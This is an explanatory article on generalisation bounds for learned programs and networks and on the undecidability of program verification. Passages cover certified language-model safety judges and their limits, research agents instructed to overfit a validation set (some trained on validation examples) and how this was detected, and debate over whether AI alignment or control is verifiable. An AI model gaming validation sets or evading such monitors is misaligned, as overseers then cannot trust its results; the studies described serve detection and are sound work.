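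Giving the model tools and asking it for a program both matter. Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking solved only one task perfectly, the parity of all the bits. When it had tools but was asked for labels instead of a program, it solved none. Two general machine-learning agents that used the same model with tools also stayed near or below chance on most tasks, because they returned trained predictors instead of explicit rules.

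To see whether the transformers simply lacked data, Singhal and colleagues trained a 75-million-parameter network on 100,000 examples for each of three tasks. It fitted the training examples almost perfectly. On new inputs of length 100, it scored 50.7% on ten-position parity, 50.4% on the cellular automaton and 59.9% on primality. On the cellular automaton with only 20 bits, it scored 99.9%.

These runs show that one way of training fails, but they don't show that gradient training must fail. Training made up to 1,000 passes over the same 100,000 examples at a single learning rate. The lower bound is on the number of fresh examples, and Barak and colleagues used a stream of fresh examples when they got networks to learn small parities.

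LLM-PV's advantage disappears on ordinary data. Singhal and colleagues tried five standard tables, including one for predicting income from census records, again with 100 examples for training and 100 for validation. They rescaled and shifted the columns by random amounts so that the model would not recognise the data. LLM-PV scored best on the mushroom table, with 72.2% against 70.8% for the runner-up. On the other four, it scored between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points below the best standard method. There may be no short rule that fits these tables exactly.

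### Validation in place of shortness

Singhal and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, if k is large enough for the proposal mass, the chosen program's population error is at most

ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of validation examples. With k = 5, m = 100 and δ = 5%, the second term is about 35 percentage points. Since guessing is wrong only 50% of the time on these tasks, the guarantee is weak even if ε is zero.

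The formula SynGuar uses to certify programs on fresh examples gives a much tighter error bound when the chosen program makes no validation errors. With five candidates, 100 validation examples and a 5% chance of failure, the population error is at most (ln 5 + ln 20)/100, or about 4.6%. The calculation does not use the proposal mass, which nobody knows in advance.

Neither formula contains the program's length, so a thousand-line program that passed the same test would get the same 4.6%. The reasoning is the same as in the Occam bound, but the union covers five candidates instead of every program of a given length.

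The bound based on length would guarantee nothing here. Singhal and colleagues calculated it for a compact ten-position parity program and found it vacuous with 200 examples. With 1,000 examples, the accuracy it guarantees depends on how one counts the symbols, and is 76.5% at best. LLM-PV's guarantee therefore comes entirely from the held-out half of the data. Shortness may still help if the model is more likely to propose short programs.

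The guarantee weakens slowly as more candidates are validated. If a million programs had gone through validation, the 4.6% would rise to 16.8%. Testing any number of ideas on the training half doesn't weaken the guarantee, because only programs that reach the validation half count. In one run on primality, GPT-5-Thinking tried rules about digits, then rules about remainders, and finally a standard primality test called Miller–Rabin, which matched every label. The calculation fails if validation scores influence later proposals, as they can when a research agent reuses one validation set.

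Chan and Cotterell derive a related bound that uses a program's probability under the language model instead of its length. If the model gives a program probability q before seeing the evaluation examples, and the program is right on all m of them, its population error is at most (ln(1/q) + ln(1/δ))/m. The proof divides the acceptable failure probability δ among the programs, giving each one q × δ. A program with a probability of one in a million gets a bound of 16.8% at 100 examples, the same as if it had been chosen from a million candidates. A long program can therefore have a good bound if the model gives it a high probability.

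These guarantees cover only inputs like those in the held-out data, and the palindrome task shows why that can matter. Singhal and colleagues describe each positive example as a random half followed by its mirror image, and each negative example as a palindrome with one bit flipped. A palindrome of 100 bits has an even number of 1s, and flipping one bit makes the number odd. A program that only checked whether the number of 1s was even would therefore score 100% on any number of test cases made this way. But it would call half of random strings palindromes, although almost none are.

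### Familiar rules and unfamiliar ones

The proposal mass depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and most of the rules it recovered, such as parity, palindromes, balanced brackets and primality, are standard textbook exercises. For ten-position parity, the published reasoning trace shows that GPT-5-Thinking set up the linear equations modulo 2 and solved them, rather than guessing among 17 trillion choices. To do this, it had to recognise the type of problem and know the algorithm for it.

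Small changes to a familiar rule can make it much harder to find. In Python, testing whether x + 47 is prime takes only a few more characters than testing whether x is prime, yet LLM-PV's accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. Five rewordings of the prompt gave between 77.9% and 86.7%. A program that added 47 and ran a reliable primality test would have scored essentially 100%, so the programs LLM-PV selected must have done something else. Singhal and colleagues interpret the result more favourably, as a sign that the model often finds a transferable structure. The bound based on length would barely change between the two tasks, although the proposal mass changed a great deal.

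SHA-256 parity is an extreme case. The program is short in Python because the standard library includes the hash function, and anyone who thought of it could quickly confirm it on 100 examples. But nothing visible in the examples would lead a model to try it.

The cellular automaton is better evidence that the model can find a rule by searching. In its trace, GPT-5-Thinking tried simple parities and then linear equations, both of which failed. It then tried combinations of other features, such as the end bits and the number of changes from 0 to 1, until one fitted. The label does depend on such features, since it is the parity of the number of blocks of 1s plus the first and last bits. The model found this rule with 200 examples, but not with 100. Singhal and colleagues expect the proposal mass to fall as programs become longer, combine more parts or look less like what the model has seen.

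### How many candidates must be tested?

Other work reduces the number of tests by choosing candidates more carefully. *BRAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FunSearch used on the order of a million samples, while more recent systems use about a hundred evaluations per run and BRAPO uses ten. Several language-model agents each propose an explanation of what limits the current program and predict the results of small experiments that take little compute. The system runs some of these experiments, gives more weight to the explanations whose predictions were accurate, and uses them to choose one candidate for a full evaluation.

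On a set of logic-optimisation problems, BRAPO scored 0.815 with ten full evaluations, compared with 0.771 for a version without the low-compute experiments and 0.617 for each of two evolutionary systems. The comparison uses three runs per system, and the low-compute experiments do not count towards the ten evaluations. BRAPO therefore saves the most compute when a full evaluation needs a lot of it, such as when it involves training a model.

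Guidance can also change which programs a search finds. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a search guided by a program's errors with uniform sampling from the same permitted set. The guided search found programs in a different region of the set, rather than the same programs sooner. Choosing the winning program on 60 examples did not lead to overfitting. However, the held-out examples differed in difficulty from the others, so the test does not directly measure generalisation.

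Careful selection among candidate programs doesn't help if none of them is correct. Chan and Cotterell tested six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,114 ordinary Python functions whose names they had hidden. They sampled about 110 programs per function, then obtained the correct outputs for the inputs that best distinguished those programs. Starting from one example, this method recovered between 17% and 33% of the functions, depending on the model. In 13% to 49% of runs, no sampled program matched all the correct outputs, and in another 34% to 63% the method chose a wrong program. Accuracy varied by at most six percentage points across four ways of choosing the inputs, because the outcome depended mainly on whether the model had proposed a correct program.

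## Can long programs and large neural networks earn the same guarantee?

The proof of the bound for short programs requires the learner to choose from a small set of hypotheses. Considering only short programs is one way to keep the set small, but there are others. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, therefore accepts the theorem but rejects reading it as a proof of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence.

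### A small set of enormous programs

To build a counterexample, Shalizi numbers all possible programs, for instance in order of length. The learner may use only the programs whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the learner has 168 programs to choose from, one for each prime up to 1,000. The first is number 16, and the second is roughly number 7.6 trillion. The third has a number with 2,185 digits, which makes the program about 7,300 bits long. The fourth is 2.3 million bits long, and nearly all the others are too long for all the world's computers to store.

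Suppose one of these programs fits all 1,000 examples. The union bound has to cover only 168 candidates, so with 99% confidence the population error is at most (ln 168 + ln 100)/1,000, or just under 1%. The general bound was 13.7% for a 30-token program with the same number of examples, so a program too large to store gets a guarantee 14 times tighter than a program of a few lines. According to Shalizi, a random set of about the same size would do just as well.

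### A code chosen in advance is a prior

The usual reply is that these programs are short in a suitable code. If we decide in advance to consider only those 168 programs, we can number them from 1 to 168 and write each number in eight bits.

This works in general because of Kraft's inequality, the starting point of *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). If no codeword is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. Conversely, any set of weights that adds up to at most 1 gives a code in which a hypothesis with weight w takes about log₂(1/w) bits. Choosing a code is therefore the same as choosing a prior, that is, deciding how much weight to give each hypothesis before seeing the data. For example, Chan and Cotterell's bound uses a program's probability under a language model as its weight.

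The theorem survives under this reply, but so does Shalizi's main point that nothing in the mathematics favours the programs a person would call simple. Shalizi adds that Occam's razor is about finding the truth, whereas the theorem is about predicting well, and a model known to be false can predict better than the true one when data are scarce. A defender of the razor has to explain why choosing the simplest theory leads to the truth more reliably than choosing the theory with the fewest letter e's. The counting argument cannot explain this, because it works equally well with a code that assigns shorter codewords to theories with fewer e's.

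Part of Occam's razor still holds. In any code, at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so a learner cannot favour everything. The guarantee is also useful only if a favoured hypothesis fits the data. On any ordinary task, almost certainly none of Shalizi's 168 programs would fit 1,000 examples. A language is good for learning if the rules that people actually encounter are short in it, and no theorem can establish whether they are, because that depends on the world.

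With enough data, the choice between general-purpose languages hardly matters. A program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the bound for a program that fits the data exactly rises by at most 0.7 percentage points at a million examples. At 1,000 examples, the same 10,000 bits make the bound vacuous, so the choice of language can determine whether a program learned from a small sample has any guarantee.

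### How much data can programs save over circuits?

In *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022) work out how much the choice of language can matter when learning a yes-or-no function of n input bits. Their learner always returns the shortest hypothesis that fits the data, so what it learns from a given dataset depends only on the language. They compare hypotheses written as programs for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, with hypotheses written as Boolean circuits, which are AND, OR and NOT gates wired together without loops. The results for circuits also hold for plain neural networks in which every connection has its own weight.

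The length-based guarantee requires at most a constant factor more examples for programs than for circuits, because a program can contain a description of a circuit and fixed code for evaluating it.

How much better programs can do depends on how long they may run:

- With no time limit, programs can reduce the number of examples by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^n/n. The functions that show this are impractical, because the program has to search through functions and circuits.
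- If programs must finish within about n^c steps, for a fixed c above 1, the saving can still grow almost in proportion to n. Loops help explain why. A program that handles bits one at a time has the same text for 100 bits as for 1,000, but a circuit needs gates for every bit.
- Under the same time limit, the saving that follows from the length-based guarantee is at most of order n^c (log n)². A circuit can imitate n^c steps of computation with about n^c log n gates, and each gate takes about log n bits to describe.

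In 2022 it was an open question whether the saving for fast programs could grow faster than n. Pinon and colleagues connect this question to classical open problems in circuit complexity, the study of how many gates a function needs. A much larger saving would require a function that a short, fast program computes but no small circuit does, and proving that no small circuit exists is very hard.

The comparison leaves out the time needed to find the shortest hypothesis, and it does not cover networks that use the same weights in several places, such as convolutional and recurrent ones. Its most important limitation is that it measures a network's length by its full wiring diagram, though the network may have a much shorter description, such as a program that rebuilds it.

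### Certifying a network from a compressed copy

PAC-Bayes bounds make it possible to use such descriptions. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In the general form, the learner may return a probability distribution over hypotheses, and the penalty measures how far that distribution has moved from the prior. For a single hypothesis with prior weight P, the penalty is ln(1/P), as in Chan and Cotterell's bound. If the weight is 2^(−L), where L is the description length in bits, the earlier bound for noisy labels carries over, and with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis satisfies

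population error ≤ observed error + √([L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2m)).

The best possible L is the length of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) explains that any valid encoding can be used instead. Its length cannot be less than that of the shortest one, so using it can only increase the penalty, which makes the bound looser but still true. Lamb and colleagues use Brotli, an ordinary file compressor, and add a few bits so that the decoder knows where the file ends. An 80-bit file takes 91 bits in their scheme.

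Compressing a large network far enough is difficult. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25.6 million parameters, and its training set has 1.28 million images. At four bits per parameter, the description takes about 102 million bits, and the formula adds 5.3 to an error rate that cannot exceed 1. For the formula to add only 0.1, the description would have to shrink to about 37,000 bits, which is less than five kilobytes.

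### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe a network by how it was trained, without listing its parameters. An older method, prequential coding, does this by storing the training data in compressed form, so that a receiver can repeat the training. But it has to reproduce the exact text, including all the unpredictable detail from which the network learned nothing. Requential coding avoids this by letting the network generate its own training data:

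1. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model, the student, and with the same random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate training samples. The shared seed lets the receiver generate the same list.
3. A second model, the teacher, which usually has the same design and trains on real data, picks one candidate. The selection rule ensures that the chosen sample has the same distribution as if the teacher had generated it.
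4. The sender stores only the number of the chosen candidate.
5. Both copies of the student train on that sample, and the process repeats.

From the stored numbers, the receiver can rebuild the trained student exactly, without the teacher or the real data.

Each choice takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of how much their predictions disagree. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 75%. Writing out the teacher's coin flips takes 0.81 bits per flip even in the best code, while picking a long sequence from the student's flips takes only about 0.19. If the models agree completely, the first candidate will do and the choice takes close to zero bits. Every message also carries a small overhead, so each sample is a batch of more than 100,000 tokens to spread that overhead out.

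Nobody can produce the code for a large model this way, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues instead draw samples directly from the teacher, measure the disagreement during training and add it up, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They don't produce the encoded file, but a generalisation bound requires only that a code of the stated length exists. The reported lengths are close estimates that leave out the overhead. In a run with 100 million parameters, chance variation would, with 99% probability, add less than 1% to the code's length.

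The code takes roughly one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a computing budget. Among models that performed equally well, the larger ones had shorter codes, even with up to about a hundred times as many parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much information training has put into a model. The larger models' codes may be shorter partly because these models use more computation in coding.

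Qiu and colleagues use the code in a bound for language models. Let C be L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term for the confidence level, and let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The bound is

training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where Σ is a non-negative term that depends on how much the loss varies. At 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,257, a code of four bits per parameter adds at least 2.0 nats to the training loss, and a code of one bit adds at least 0.6. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

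For models of up to a billion parameters trained on web text, the requential bound beats the previous best method, which stores parameters at four bits each, even if this rounding is assumed to do no harm. The requential bound also gets tighter as the models grow. Qiu and colleagues give the billion-parameter bounds only as curves, but they report figures for smaller models that predict text character by character. With 2 billion characters of training data, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Uniform guessing among the 96 possible characters would score 4.56. When trained on 20 characters per parameter, the largest of these models had a bound 0.26 nats above its training loss.

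In a fit to the five largest models, the code length per parameter falls as a power of model size. If the trend continues, the gap will shrink to zero. But when Qiu and colleagues trained a model for many passes over the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. The training loss kept falling after that, but the code grew faster.

The guarantee bounds only the average log loss on the next token, which does not directly measure whether an answer is true or a program is correct. It applies to the student, whose predictions are mixed with a small uniform probability, and not to the teacher or an ordinarily trained model. The average is also over the contexts in the training text, so it in effect measures how well the student would predict if each token were drawn again, given the text that actually came before it. A bound on this average is a weaker guarantee than good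 performance on new documents.

### Certificates for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a task, so the description has to cover only the changes to that model. The base model is part of the decoder and adds nothing to the description's length, however large it is, provided that nobody used the certification examples to build it.

Lamb and colleagues apply this to language-model judges, which decide whether another model's answer to a prompt is safe. They adapted five judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The standard method, LoRA, freezes the base model and trains small additional matrices. Their variant, LoRA-GT, can train as few as one number per layer. At one number per layer, a 32-layer model needs 64 bits if each number is rounded to two bits. Ordinary rounding would add a 16-bit scale for every layer, or 512 bits, but LoRA-GT shares one scale among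 all layers, which brings the total to 80 bits.

At 95% confidence, the simple formula above adds about 20 percentage points to the observed error for an 80-bit file with 792 examples, the size of Lamb and colleagues' smallest dataset, and about one point with the 300,567 examples of their largest. Lamb and colleagues use a sharper formula. On the largest dataset, they certify that LoRA-GT judges err on at most 16.9% to 22.6% of cases, depending on the model. Standard LoRA changes take at least 800,000 bits, and the bound on error for those judges is 100% even on the largest dataset. But the LoRA-GT judges' error rates in testing were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges. The guarantee also no longer holds if the monitored model, its instructions or the mix of prompts changes.

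Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer. The tasks cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. The model's answers are random, which the usual proof does not allow for, so Zhu and colleagues write each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and random noise whose distribution does not depend on the model. They can then treat the noise as part of the input.

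One method first trains a 4-billion-parameter model with a large LoRA change, then trains a student with a far smaller change to imitate it, and finally rounds the student's numbers to five levels. The bound's length penalty counts only the student's description, so using more capacity to search for a good model doesn't increase the penalty. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The certified accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6% to 11% of the student's measured accuracy. In three of the domains, the length penalty was 7% to 8%, which corresponds to a file of about one kilobyte.

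In the programming domain, an answer counts as correct if it passes the task's unit tests. The certificate therefore concerns how often the model's programs pass such tests.

### Measures that need no compressed file

Yang and colleagues ask whether a network's training record can show how compressible the network is. They split the labelled examples into 40 blocks and encode each block's labels using a network trained on the earlier blocks. From the total number of bits, they subtract the bits the final network needs to encode all the labels. The difference, called the prequential regret, is large if the network had to learn a great deal from the data.

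Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, while an estimate of the information stored in the weights correlated at only 0.08. Yang and colleagues also prove that, under a condition nobody can check directly, the expected regret is at least as large as a kind of description length for the weights. Three badly underfitted networks on a related dataset had negative regret, though a description length cannot be negative.

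The paper's generalisation bounds are much weaker evidence. They apply to a fixed pool of examples, split at random into training and test sets, and the proof divides the acceptable failure probability by the number of possible splits. If the test set holds n examples and a network is wrong on exactly n examples in the pool, the probability that a random split puts all of its mistakes in the test set is one divided by the number of splits. The bounds are allowed to fail only with an even smaller probability, so they cannot rule out a test error of 100%. Training errors do not tighten the bounds, so they are vacuous for every network, however small its regret, and the answer to the paper's title question depends on the correlations.

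Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, offer certificates for 30 image classifiers with up to 645 million parameters, without compressing them. They divide the possible inputs into 200 regions, and their bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how the training images are spread among the regions. When they place the regions at random, this term is 36.65 percentage points for every network.

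The theorem cannot hold for every network. A network could memorise the training images and answer wrongly on every other image. Its training error would be zero, so the theorem would certify an error of at most 36.65%, although its error on new images would be close to 100%. The proof fixes the trained network and then treats its training images as if they were still random. A valid bound has to account for the network's dependence on those images, whether by using the network's description length or by testing it on fresh data.

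### Research strategies in 32 tokens

Research agents raise the same problem when they repeatedly consult one validation set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether the strategies these agents find have short descriptions. A strategy with a short description can contain little information about the validation set.

The experiment used three language-model agents in turn. An explorer repeatedly changed a training script, trained a model and received its validation score. A compressor read the record of this search and summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh reproducer received the summary and the training data, but not the validation set, code or search record, and tried to match the explorer's result. The eight datasets covered census tables, gene expression, sentiment, images, text and human preferences.

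The explorers improved on their best score 41 times. In 38 of those cases, reproducers given 32-token summaries came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. The failures were on two image datasets, where the summary left out necessary detail. In one language-modelling run, the strategy contained about 30 non-default choices, and performance held up with summaries as short as 16 tokens but dropped sharply at eight. With an empty prompt, reproducers did no better than the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

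Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explorers overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or wrong labels, which reward memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on a separate holdout set. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at each of those 38, a sensitivity of 100%. They also failed at six of the other 64, a specificity of 91%.

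This kind of overfitting was easy to detect. Explorers often trained on the validation examples, which a reproducer without access to them could not do, however long its summary was. The experiment does not show that short summaries would expose a subtler dependence on the validation set.

The formal guarantee for the summaries is loose, and it covers only the reproducer's model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token message allows an error of about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence.

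A second experiment gives a guarantee for the explorer itself. After each attempt, the explorer learned only whether it had beaten its best score so far. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to a seventh improvement. Once the training data and the explorer's random choices are fixed, each sequence leads to one model, so the union bound has to cover only that many models. On the five classification datasets, the bound gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, the restricted explorers did as well as those that saw full scores.

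A strategy can fit in 32 tokens only because the language model that interprets it already contains a great deal of information about machine learning. Like any code, the model has to be independent of the validation data. If its pretraining included those data, a few tokens could draw on far more information about them than the token count indicates. Bertran and colleagues think this unlikely in their experiments, because reproduction failed when the summaries became too short, but they note that a direct test would require datasets collected after the model was trained.

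## Why can no procedure verify every property of every program?

The guarantees described so far come from counting candidate programs or testing them on data, so nobody has to understand the code. Formal verification works on the code itself. No tool can correctly report, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification, because no general method can determine even whether a program stops.

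### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program M and any input w, whether M eventually stops when it runs on w. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this.

Suppose some program D could verify every property of every program, including whether it halts on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, G, that takes the text of any program p as input. G uses D to check whether p halts when given its own text, then does the opposite: it loops forever if D outputs yes and halts if D outputs no. When G runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if D outputs that G halts, and halts if D outputs that G loops forever. D is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

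Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, calls a set confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every member and never confirms a non-member. The set of programs that halt is confirmable, but the set of programs that run forever is not. If it were, one could solve the halting problem by running both procedures side by side until one of them gave an answer, but no procedure can do this for every program.

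### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning what it returns for each input and on which inputs it never returns. For example, "returns the maximum of every non-empty list" is semantic, while "contains a while loop" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

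The maximum program is enough to show why. Given any program M and input w, build this program:

```
run M on w and ignore the result
set m to the first number in the list
for each v in the list:
    if v exceeds m, set m to v
return m
```

If M halts on w, the program then returns the correct maximum of any non-empty list. If M runs forever, the program never gets past its first line and returns nothing. It is therefore a correct maximum program exactly when M halts on w. A procedure that could tell whether any given program is a correct maximum program would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

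To prove the theorem for any other property, consider a program that runs forever on every input. If it lacks the property, choose a program that has it and add the line "run M on w" at the start. The combined program has the property exactly when M halts on w. If the program that runs forever has the property, choose a program that lacks it instead, and the combined program lacks the property exactly when M halts on w.

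The second case covers a weaker kind of correctness, "never returns a wrong maximum", which a program satisfies if it never returns anything. If we put "run M on w" in front of the faulty program that starts m at 0, the combined program never returns a wrong maximum exactly when M runs forever on w.

M can be an ordinary, readable program. For example, it could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. Pérez-Acle, who uses the same example, lists the conjecture as open, with no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Verifying that the combined program never returns a wrong maximum would require proving the conjecture.

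### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still verify particular ones, as the short proof for the maximum loop showed. Sometimes they can even verify a program whose behaviour depends on a famous conjecture. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's AI system Claude in November 2026, so we now know that the machine runs forever. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

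The theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of a program having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them. Reading the text can sometimes settle a question about behaviour too. For example, a program with no instruction for deleting files, and no way to call other code, will not delete any.

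Researchers disagree about how far Rice's theorem applies to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody can guarantee control over every possible intelligent machine, because doing so would solve the halting problem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding such traits is not necessarily impossible.

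### Three ways out

One way around this limit is to let the checker answer "don't know". A checker that always gave this answer would never be wrong, so a checker's usefulness depends on how often it gives a definite answer. Pérez-Acle tested such checkers on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language, and they made no mistakes. They certified 98.2% of the programs for safety, which here means never performing one forbidden operation. For confidentiality, which means publishing the same output whatever the value of a secret bit, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known.

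Any checker that never wrongly certifies a program as safe must miss infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, they could be added to the checker as a list, and it would then confirm every safe program, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle also shows how to write one of the missed programs. The program searches for evidence that would make the checker certify it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. Since the checker is never wrong, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but never certified. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the program was fewer than 950 characters longer than the checker.

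Another approach is to restrict the language so that the hard cases cannot arise, for example by excluding loops or limiting how long programs may run. Many automatic verification tools depend on such restrictions.

The remaining option is to require each program to come with a proof. The program's author must find the proof, often using an interactive theorem prover, and the checker only has to confirm that each step is valid.

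Any fixed proof system that proves only true statements will be unable to prove some correct programs correct. Suppose such a system could prove, for every program that never returns a wrong maximum, that it never does so. To find out whether M halts on w, one could put "run M on w" in front of the faulty maximum program, then run M while searching through all possible proofs about the combined program. Either M would halt or a proof would turn up that the combined program never returns a wrong maximum. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

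### What a restricted language costs

A language in which every program halts seems to avoid the problem. A simple way to get one is to allow only loops whose number of passes is fixed before the loop starts. Programs in this language can still run M for a limited number of steps:

```
set m to the maximum of the list
run M on w for as many steps as the list has elements
if M has halted, return m + 1
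otherwise return m
```

This program always halts. If M runs forever on w, the program is right on every list. If M halts after a billion steps, the program is right on every list with fewer than a billion elements and wrong on all the others. The program is correct exactly when M never halts, so no procedure can decide correctness in this language either. Pérez-Acle uses almost the same construction to show that no procedure can confirm, for every program that always answers, that it does so. The difficulty comes from the infinite number of possible inputs.

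Testing can find a fault if one exists, but nobody can say in advance how long the test lists need to be. A sample of lists with a few hundred elements would not reveal a fault that first appears at a billion elements, though the statistical bound would still hold.

If the inputs have a fixed size and the code has no loops, correctness is decidable, because a checker could try every input. Five 64-bit numbers have 2^320 possible combinations, about 10^96, so in practice a checker needs a better method. But no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

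Checking whether a loop-free program is correct is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a given logical formula true. For any formula with n variables, we can write a loop-free program that computes the maximum but changes its answer when n bits of the input, read as the variables' values, make the formula true. The program is correct exactly when no choice of values makes the formula true.

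Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check and that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Correctness of loop-free code is coNP-complete, which means the same thing with yes and no answers swapped. A single bad input proves that a program is wrong, because loop-free code runs quickly and the right maximum is easy to compute, but no known form of evidence for a program's correctness is always short and quick to check.

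Limiting the running time instead of removing loops can make the worst case even harder. Running a program for T steps shows whether it performs a forbidden operation within that limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program. The proof constructs a short program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the limit, its answer is wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs for seven checkers that did not use the full T steps, at eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. At every limit, each checker was wrong about the program built against it.

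Real computers have finite memory, so questions about how their programs behave are decidable in principle. A computer with m bits of memory must halt or return to an earlier state within 2^m steps, and once it returns to an earlier state it only repeats itself. But even with a few hundred bits, running 2^m steps would take far too long. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025, according to Gumbau Mezquita, that restricting AI systems to finite designs that always halt would make their alignment decidable. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system can still be intractable, and that no algorithm can confirm every property that holds for finite systems of all sizes. Someone who deploys a single system doesn't need a guarantee for all sizes, but may still be unable to check that one system in practice.

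### Short programs can be just as hard

Some short programs are hard to verify, even though the statistical bound gets tighter as programs get shorter. The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows this using Turing machines that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. A machine with n states has a table of 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each entry fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, or else stops the machine. S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take from a tape of 0s and still halt.

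Knowing S(n) would settle the halting problem for all of the finitely many n-state machines, because any machine still running after S(n) steps would never halt. No procedure can therefore compute S(n) for every n.

Mathematicians had established the first four values, 1, 6, 21 and 107, by 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum. An online collaboration proved it in 2024 with the interactive theorem prover Coq, as Blanchard and colleagues describe.

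There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables. The proof skips redundant ones, which leaves 181,385,789 machines, and determines whether each of them halts. Almost all of its general methods show that a machine never halts by finding a set of situations that includes the starting situation, that no step of the machine leads out of, and in which the machine never halts. The proof for the maximum loop used the same kind of reasoning, with a statement that stayed true after every pass.

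No general method worked on the last 13 machines, each of which needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long, although a five-state machine's table takes only 44 bits to write down. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate most of the full five-state proof into Lean, and that the last part was finished on July 25.

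A six-state table takes 56 bits, less than a third of the 180 bits in a program of the maximum length, 30 tokens. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, whose halting was still undecided on October 30, 2026. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly applying a simple arithmetic rule to a number. Probability arguments suggest that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody has proved it.

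For some slightly larger machines, a proof is impossible from the standard axioms. Mathematicians can derive nearly all their results from Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. One such machine goes through every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, no such proof exists and the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

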